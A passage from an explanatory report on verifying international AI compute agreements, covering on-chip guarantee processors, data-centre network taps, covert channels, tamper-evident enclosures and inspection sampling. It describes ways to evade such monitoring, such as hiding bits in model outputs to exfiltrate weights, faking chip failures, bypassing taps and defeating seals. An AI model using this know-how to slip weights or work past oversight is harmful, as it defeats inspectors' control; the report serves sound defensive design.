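| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total at A is the correct 3,000. If each device kept only one running total, B would return its result with a count of 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. At 28 bytes for each identifier and count, a log with separate entries for a million accelerators takes up about 28 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange.

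An operator could still try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as "training data". The interlock therefore hashes all data from outside and records the amount. Either an auditor has to confirm what the data is, or the operator has to prove that it existed some months earlier. If a run may use at most 10²⁶ operations and outside data has to wait three months, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations requires ten runs with nine waits between them, which takes at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.) Parallel runs have to exchange data constantly, so a delay of a few seconds might make it impractical to split training among them.

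The method prevents double counting, but it cannot correct a false count from an individual accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock has an accurate local count, which they suggest taking from the performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip or its power use. If the operator can falsify those readings, the certificate will have a valid signature but a wrong total. The design therefore needs a trustworthy counter inside the accelerator, or a guarantee processor that can check the accelerator's work.

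### How long new hardware would take

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG components to all leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, an estimate based on how quickly past generations of Nvidia chips lost their share of total computing power. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work. If manufacturers began in January 2027, new chips would displace the old ones between late 2030 and the end of 2034. The wait would be longer if companies bought new chips more slowly than they do now.

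Ansari cites a separate estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for chips to spread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Aarne worked on both.

Components added to existing servers could be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne think a dedicated project with $10 million to $100 million could reach deployment in two to four years, if the parts are easy to fit. In April 2025, their goal was large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the big data centres they were planning. By their timetable, only a firmware update or an added component could still come close to that date.

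### Recording the traffic instead

Inspectors who cannot wait for new chips and do not trust the old ones can use external devices to monitor the connections around the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such devices could be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable. One option is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable.

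*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presents the most detailed design for a tap at the boundary of a data centre. A gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves, and neither side has to trust the other's processors.

1. A device called an active warden overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as the port number. It uses random numbers that the operator and the inspector produce together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result.
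2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
3. A hash processor hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the inspector, over optical fibre.
4. A splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, gives the operator a copy of this signal. The operator recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else went to the inspector.
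5. The operator stores the original data. Months later, the inspector can pick a hash at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

Rerunning samples of the declared work will keep confirming the record if the operator did that work all day. An operator that used part of the cluster for something else has to explain the traffic from that period with work that the cluster did not do.

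Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage for 100,000 Hopper GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second

Over a year this comes to 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for each 28-terabyte drive, the operator would pay about €22.5 million for the drives alone, which Cankaya and colleagues put at under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Sending several tokens in each packet would greatly reduce this cost and protect users' privacy. With one token per packet, an inspector could hash every token in the model's vocabulary of about 200,000, look up each recorded hash and read the conversation. Cankaya and colleagues recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or a single hash for about 100 packets.

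### What could still leave unnoticed

The gateway is meant to keep the results of forbidden work from leaving the data centre, but it does not stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could still get out.

The largest gap is in the model's own answers. When the secure facility reruns a model, small rounding differences between chips can change the output, so the check has to tolerate some mismatches. An operator can use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that makes

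200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At this rate, a one-terabyte model could be transferred out in under three days. The estimate assumes that the operator controls every answer, but even at a tenth of the rate, the transfer would take less than a month.

The facility can in principle remove the rounding differences and reproduce the same bits if the operator records how it grouped requests, which software it used and how it divided the work among chips. Cankaya has demonstrated this in software for one small language model, though the program is not yet optimised for speed.

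Other hidden channels carry much less data. An operator could fake chip failures and encode information in their timing. A cluster of this size would have about 96 real failures a day, and each fake one could encode about 13 bits, so an operator who stayed within the normal rate could send roughly 1,250 bits a day. This is far too little to send a model but enough for a short answer, such as a password or the result of a yes-or-no question. An inspector worried about secret work with such short results also needs evidence from inside the cluster.

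### Designing for two parties that trust neither chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, describes a larger system built around these taps. The system is meant for rival states and avoids any chip that both would have to trust. Cankaya chose this approach because nuclear arms control researchers, by Cankaya's account, tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

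In this system, the secure facility is a set of at least three small clusters inside the operator's data centre. The operator, the inspector and a third party each supply one, from different manufacturers. The clusters receive the same data and rerun the same work, and a result leaves the facility only if their outputs match. That result can be just a pass, or the hashes of suspicious records.

Random sampling keeps the amount of work low. If a share *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random,

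probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An inspector who checks 300 records has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one if 1 per cent are false. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. The method suits large violations, because a single false record among a million would escape 3,000 checks 99.7 per cent of the time.

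The system assumes that the tapped link is the machines' only way to communicate with the outside, so guards and cameras must record everyone who enters and every device they touch, and sensors must detect radio and sound signals. It also assumes that inspectors can examine the optical parts, if necessary by taking some to a laboratory, and that both sides want to avoid being caught. Cankaya treats this last assumption as an advantage for the inspector, since a state that cheats in secret fails if it is discovered even once. The same assumption means that the system offers no protection against a state that openly leaves the agreement, because the tap cannot stop the chips from running.

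Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. A group of a few hundred accelerators can serve users on its own, and the traffic at its edge is mostly readable questions and answers. A large training run may fill a whole cluster, so the inspector has to either monitor the edge of the whole cluster or tap the much faster links between its accelerators, which carry long arrays of numbers that mean little on their own.

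An inspector could also install power meters. In one scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator declares its work, a trusted cluster reruns samples of it, and the inspector checks that the declared work adds up to the total work estimated from the meter readings. The meters don't reveal the operator's data, which should make them easier for the operator to accept. But researchers still have to work out how much power a given workload should draw on a given cluster, and according to Ansari, no published study reports the false alarm rate for detecting training by its power use.

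### What has been built

Network taps are the most mature of these technologies. Cankaya reports that the German stock exchange uses 60 Arista devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and that about 100 American telecommunications providers have probes for court-ordered interception. In both cases, one party owns the tap and everyone relies on it.

The parts that would let two hostile parties share a tap are less advanced. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden built directly into the circuits of a reconfigurable chip, which nobody has made yet. The Oxford gateway is a Python simulation that processed about 39 megabits a second. The data centre in the storage example sends out 320,000 megabits a second, about 8,000 times as much. This gap looks like an engineering problem,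 since Cankaya and colleagues note that Google handles 37,000 megabits a second on an ordinary server. They expect a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

That would still leave the security untested. In a July 2025 review of the field, Baker and colleagues concluded that operators could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research had made substantial progress.

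### The backdoor objection

Embedded monitors are designed to be hard for the owner to remove, which makes buyers suspicious. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor.

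A few days later, the company's chief security officer publicly argued against building in such controls. He said a secret means of access or shutdown would be a permanent flaw that criminals and hostile states could also find. He compared it with the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip promoted by the US government. The government would have held copies of the keys, and researchers soon found flaws in the chip. He accepted optional software that the owner knows about and can switch off, such as a function for finding a lost phone. That standard would permit Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence but rule out any monitor imposed on an unwilling owner.

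The FlexHEG proposal addresses the secrecy part of this objection. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, so that a buyer in any country can read it. They also keep the tamper-response mechanism separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the mechanism remotely. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly selected chips. They also suggest that a device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree. Open designs for the root of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, could provide a starting point.

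Scanning can miss some kinds of sabotage. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuit. Cankaya notes that such a change is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Reconfigurable chips are harder to sabotage this way because the factory does not know in advance which circuit the owner will load.

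The objection is also about who has power over the chip, and publishing the design does not settle that. If the guarantee processor only signs statements, the owner can decide whether to install updates, since each statement shows which version produced it. If the processor must also enforce future rules, it has to be able to stop the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues describe a processor that blocks the chip unless the owner installs an update at set intervals, for example every three months. Everyone would know about this function, but it would still give others control over whether the chip runs.

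To prevent abuse, Petrie and Aarne propose that updates require signatures from several parties, such as a set number of states. This would protect a country from any one rival, but not from a majority. They also consider a basic mode that nobody could revoke, in which the chip would run at reduced speed. However, a security flaw in that mode could be repaired only with the owner's cooperation.

A monitor that can only report is therefore easier for a buyer in China to accept than one that can stop the chip. The Oxford gateway comes closest to a report-only monitor, since the inspector receives only hashes and the operator can check each one. But none of these proposals makes the accelerator itself open to inspection. A buyer who suspects a hidden function inside an Nvidia GPU would have just as much reason to suspect it after installing a fully open monitor beside it.

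## Making physical tampering visible

An owner-operator can extract a server processor's attestation key for under $1,000, and can defeat a network tap by running a second cable around it. Both attacks require touching the hardware, so an inspector needs a barrier that shows when somebody has done so.

The barrier can be tamper-evident, leaving a trace for an inspector to find on the next visit, or tamper-responsive, reacting at once, for example by erasing keys. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough if the inspector only wants to verify how an operator has used its chips. If the operator has also made promises about future use, they want an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the device that enforces those promises. The owner of a secret model also needs a tamper-responsive barrier, because a broken seal would only reveal the theft after the data was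 taken.

### How each barrier detects entry

| Barrier | How it detects entry | What it needs to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Seal with random features | The pattern no longer matches the inspector's earlier photograph | Visits, and a photograph that nobody can swap |
| Conductive mesh | A cut or displaced wire changes the mesh's resistance or capacitance | Constant power, usually with a battery |
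| Key-generating envelope | Damage changes the measurements from which the device derives its key | Measurements that stay stable with age and temperature |
| Radio sensing | A foreign object changes how radio waves travel inside the case | Constant power, a metal case and a reference reading |
| Motion sensing | A sensor registers that someone has moved the device or stopped it from spinning | Constant power and, in spinning designs, reliable moving parts |
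| Cameras | The footage shows someone approaching or opening the hardware | Power, a trusted link and someone to check the footage |

A seal with random features can be as simple as a coat of lacquer with glitter in it. To hide a break in the coat, an attacker would have to put every particle back in its original position. The seal needs no power, but it shows tampering only when somebody inspects it.

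A mesh is a layer of fine conductors around the circuit board. A small circuit continuously measures the mesh and raises an alarm if a drill or needle disturbs it. Designers often add sensors for temperature, voltage, light and radiation, because an attacker may try to disable the alarm circuit before cutting through the mesh. If the battery powering the circuit runs out, the device can no longer show that nobody has opened it.

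A key-generating envelope avoids the battery. It applies the principle of the physically unclonable function to the wall of the enclosure, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests for AI hardware:

1. Before delivery, the device measures electrical properties of the envelope, such as the capacitance between pairs of conductors, and derives a key from them.
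2. It encrypts its critical data with the key and does not store the key.
3. At each start, it repeats the measurements and derives the key again.
4. If somebody drilled through the envelope while the power was off, the measurements give a different key and the data stays unreadable.

Petrie and Aarne point out several limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, so a running device also needs active sensing, which can react within milliseconds. An attacker with very fine probes might read the key from the chip's wiring while the device is using it. If the encrypted data is the accelerator's firmware, one leaked copy could make every opened device usable again. The envelope therefore seems better suited to protecting an attestation key, since each device has its own and the vendor doesn't need to keep a copy.

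Götte and Scheuermann proposed using motion sensing in a security module that spins at more than 500 revolutions a minute, so an attacker has to stop it or work on a moving target. Spinning a rack full of cables and coolant pipes would be very hard, so a more realistic use of motion sensors there is to detect when someone shifts or opens the rack.

Cameras are the easiest barrier to add, since most data centres already have them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose overlapping systems of ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. They argue that such sensors, if installed properly, can detect tampering without revealing what the chips compute, but warn that sensor data can leak secrets. For example, power readings taken 1,000 times a second can expose data from a GPU. The operator would have to approve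 each sensor's resolution, and the inspector would have to check that the footage was live.

### Seals and security modules

In the 1990s, Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 kinds of security seal, some of them in critical uses, and found quick, cheap and simple ways to defeat them all. The attackers could practise on spare seals, and an operator under inspection could do the same. The group suggested countermeasures for many of the attacks, often a change in how people inspect the seal.

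Petrie and Aarne also report that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they doubt that an operator could break the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Whether anyone would notice depends on the other barriers. If a practised team needed five minutes for each seal, 1,000 seals would take about 83 hours, which is feasible in a building without independent cameras.

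Banks and cloud companies keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, which are small computers in protective cases. The US government certifies them under the FIPS 140 standard (currently FIPS 140-3), which has four levels. According to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021), modules at level 3 and above have to detect physical attacks and erase their secrets.

Protection varies a good deal even among these modules. A module that Amazon uses, certified at level 3 for physical security, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers the erasure. Such a switch detects an opened cover but may miss a small hole drilled through the case. IBM's 4767 coprocessor, certified at level 4, has a mesh all around it and sensors for voltage and temperature.

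Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines, and found no public report of a successful attack on them. They add that researchers broke an older IBM coprocessor. The best-known attack on such a coprocessor, at Cambridge in 2001, exploited its software and left the enclosure intact.

The lack of publicly known attacks is only moderately reassuring, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and few outsiders test them. Other defences that appeared to be certified have failed when tested. Staat and colleagues cite a study in which Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson used a needle to bypass the protection of two payment terminals and record card details and PINs. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could probably get into the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device.

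### Radio sensing inside a server

A mesh is difficult to manufacture at the size of a server, and nobody can open it for a repair and close it again. Staat and colleagues tested radio as an alternative. Two antennas inside the metal case measure how strongly signals between 2 and 9 gigahertz (GHz) travel from one to the other. Anything that enters the case changes the reflections. For each frequency, the system compares the current strength *a* with the reference strength *b*:

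deviation = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

The deviation is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 if they are very different. The system averages the deviation over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

A working server makes this harder, because its fans and changing temperature also affect the signal. The researchers therefore took 300 readings under varying loads before the test and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. A robot then pushed needles through holes in the lid for ten days, while the processors alternated between idling and full load.

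*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) repeated the method in a desktop computer, using a thinner needle. It also tested a much narrower band, because a system that transmits across 7 GHz may interfere with other radio services and break regulations.

| Test | Equipment | Needle positions detected, with no false alarms |
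|---|---|---|
| Server, 1 mm needle inserted 40 mm | Laboratory analyser | 114–116 of 117 |
| The same | Radio chips costing under $5 each | 90–108 of 117 |
| Desktop computer, 0.3 mm needle inserted 20 mm | Laboratory analyser, 7 GHz band | 250 of 250 |
| The same | Laboratory analyser, 0.02 GHz band | 57 of 250 |

These detection rates apply only to the parts of the case that the radio covers well. The server had 170 positions where a needle could go in, but Staat and colleagues left out 53 of them, nearly all because the signal there was too weak. If the system had missed all 53, it would have detected about two thirds of the total. The system is also insensitive close to the walls. They did not test plastic needles carrying a very thin wire, which should disturb the signal less.

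Both teams had no false alarms, but they set the threshold just high enough that no normal reading crossed it, so this is weak evidence of how rare false alarms would be in use. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.3 a day. A fleet of 10,000 servers could then have 3,000 false alarms a day. Ruling this out would take a much longer test on many servers.

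An attacker who has built a copy of the server might also learn to imitate the reference signal. To prevent this, Shaygan Tabar and colleagues added a panel of 64 small reflectors that the system can switch between two states. Each setting of the panel has its own reference reading, and the attacker does not know which setting comes next. The panel's setting also affects sensitivity, with the share of needles missed in one narrow band ranging from 36 to 70 per cent.

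### Heat, cables and repairs

A security module can sit in a closed case because it produces little heat. An accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts and needs fast connections to many other chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and cabling as unsolved problems for accelerator enclosures, because heat and data have to pass through the enclosure without leaving an opening for an attacker.

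Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to let the heat out. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both the chip and the plate can be thicker, but air or liquid must pass through it. For air cooling, they suggest a metal foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. A radio sensor could check the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. They do not report tests of these designs.

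Cables are easier to deal with because encryption can protect data outside the enclosure. The designer then has to keep every key, and every place where the data is unencrypted, inside the barrier.

Repairs may be the hardest problem. Cankaya and colleagues' figure of about 96 chip failures a day among 200,000 GPUs works out to roughly one failure per GPU every 5.7 years. The table applies this rate to enclosures of different sizes.

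| Enclosure | Average time between GPU failures | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5.7 years | An attacker needs advanced laboratory tools | The chip maker has to redesign the package |
| Server with 8 GPUs | 260 days | It can fit a standard server tray | Coolant and many fast cables cross the barrier |
| Rack with 72 GPUs | 29 days | The fastest links stay inside | One successful break-in exposes 72 GPUs |
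| Room with 10,000 GPUs | 5 hours | Existing hardware needs no redesign | Technicians have to enter every day |

A larger enclosure is quicker to develop, but somebody has to open it more often. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators so the system can tolerate a few failures. But at the rate above, a sealed rack would lose 12 or 13 of its 72 GPUs in a year, so a few spares would be enough only if a restart fixed most of the faults. Spares work better in a rack where all GPUs connect through central switches than in a grid like the one Google uses for its own AI chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

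Harack and colleagues favour enclosing a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work on one task. They would have an inspector watch each repair, since a technician replacing a chip could also tamper with its neighbours. A site with 100 racks of 72 GPUs would have between three and four failures a day, so inspectors would need to be there almost constantly. The operator could instead leave failed chips switched off and replace them all during a monthly visit, though some hardware would then sit idle.

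There are established ways to protect a room. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to prevent theft of model weights, specifies entrances with two doors that admit one person at a time, walls that block radio signals, and shielded racks. These measures keep out intruders but not the operator's own staff, so an inspector would also need cameras and door sensors that the staff cannot alter.

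For military users who may not want to reveal where their accelerators are, Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a shipping container, which both sides inspect before its owner takes it to a secret location. Sensors inside would keep reporting that nobody has opened it. They acknowledge that the proposal is speculative. Another state could set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse, note exactly when the sensors registered it, and calculate the container's position. The owner would also have to bring the container back for repairs.

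An enclosure of any size only preserves what was inside when it was sealed. If one side inspects the hardware and then hands it over, the other can alter it before sealing. Harack and colleagues therefore propose a joint facility where engineers from both sides examine and seal the equipment together. They know of no way, even in such a facility, to examine an advanced chip completely without destroying it.

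Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure for accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that data centres could start using it within one to three years. They recommend starting with a study of how often technicians open AI servers, and having an independent team try to break the enclosure. As a rough guide, they expect companies to accept an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent ordinarily, and perhaps 5 per cent if regulation requires it.

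### How many devices to inspect

An inspector cannot examine every seal in a large data centre, but a random sample can find widespread tampering. The calculation resembles the one for checking random records of past work, except that an inspector can look at an altered device and miss the alteration. If a share *p* of the devices is altered and an inspection finds an alteration with probability *q*, then after *n* inspections

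probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *pq*)

| Share altered | Chance that an inspection finds the alteration | Inspections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a fleet so large that removing inspected devices from the pool makes no real difference. In a fleet of 1,000 with 10 altered devices, 258 inspections are enough if each one is reliable. In a fleet of 100 with one altered device, the inspector has to examine 95.

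It also assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence the choice. If the operator learns a day early which devices will be inspected, it can replace their seals. The inspector also has to draw the sample from a complete list of devices, since a random sample of declared devices will never include a hidden one.

The value of *q* matters as much as the sample size, and Johnston's results suggest it could be low for a cheap seal and a hurried inspector. Repeating the same inspection may not help. If an attacker has made a perfect copy of a seal, the inspector will miss it the second time too. A different method, such as checking the camera footage for that rack, gives the inspector a more independent chance of detecting the tampering.

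If accidents break one seal in 1,000, a sample of 299 has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one broken seal even when nobody has tampered with any of them. A single broken seal should therefore lead to a closer examination of the device and its neighbours before anyone accuses the operator of cheating.

Inspecting a sample of devices is poor protection against an attacker who needs to alter only one. Harack and colleagues give the example of a modified component inside a pod that can read large amounts of unencrypted data. In a fleet of 100,000 devices, 299 inspections have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding that component, so guarding against such an attack requires a working alarm on every enclosure.

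### When evidence comes too late

Ansari's case for relying on detection, as nuclear inspectors do, is strong if even the best enclosures cannot keep a state out. A state that wants to train a large model in secret has to alter many devices, and each one is another chance for an inspector to discover the violation. Cheating then makes sense only if the gain exceeds the expected loss:

gain from cheating > probability of discovery × cost of discovery

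To deter the operator, the penalty has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of discovery is 95 per cent, but 20 times the gain if the chance is 5 per cent.

Evidence of tampering also limits the damage from a stolen attestation key. If an inspector finds that somebody has opened a server, the inspectorate can revoke the server's key and stop relying on any report it signed since the last inspection that found no tampering. Without a tamper-evident enclosure, inspectors might never discover the theft.

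But a seal deters only operators that fear discovery. Like a network tap, it cannot stop a state from openly leaving the agreement and continuing to use the accelerators.

The deterrent can also fail if the forbidden work is quick. The data centre in Gloria Z's example could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours using all 10,000 of its GPUs. If inspectors came every 90 days, the operator could break the seals after one visit and finish the work months before the next.

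An alarm that reports tampering immediately would reduce this delay. Harack and colleagues suggest that the inspector send cryptographic challenges to the protected hardware every few seconds, so that the inspector notices an interruption almost at once. The method fails if the operator has already copied the keys. Network faults will also cause interruptions. The alarm helps only if other states can respond within hours.

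If an operator no longer fears discovery, the enclosure can stop it only by disabling the chips. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage through the chip, and a manufacturer could add them to existing designs. Thousands of tiny one-way switches inside the chip could permanently change its circuits, but only if the chip maker builds them in. The option they regard as most experimental is a reactive coating that could burn the chip.

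All three make false alarms very expensive. If each server had one false alarm every 100 years, a fleet of 10,000 would still lose 100 servers a year. A rival could also try to set off the alarms on purpose, for example by jamming a radio sensor. States would probably accept a seal much more readily than a device that can destroy their own data centre, but only such a device constrains a state that has decided to break the agreement openly.
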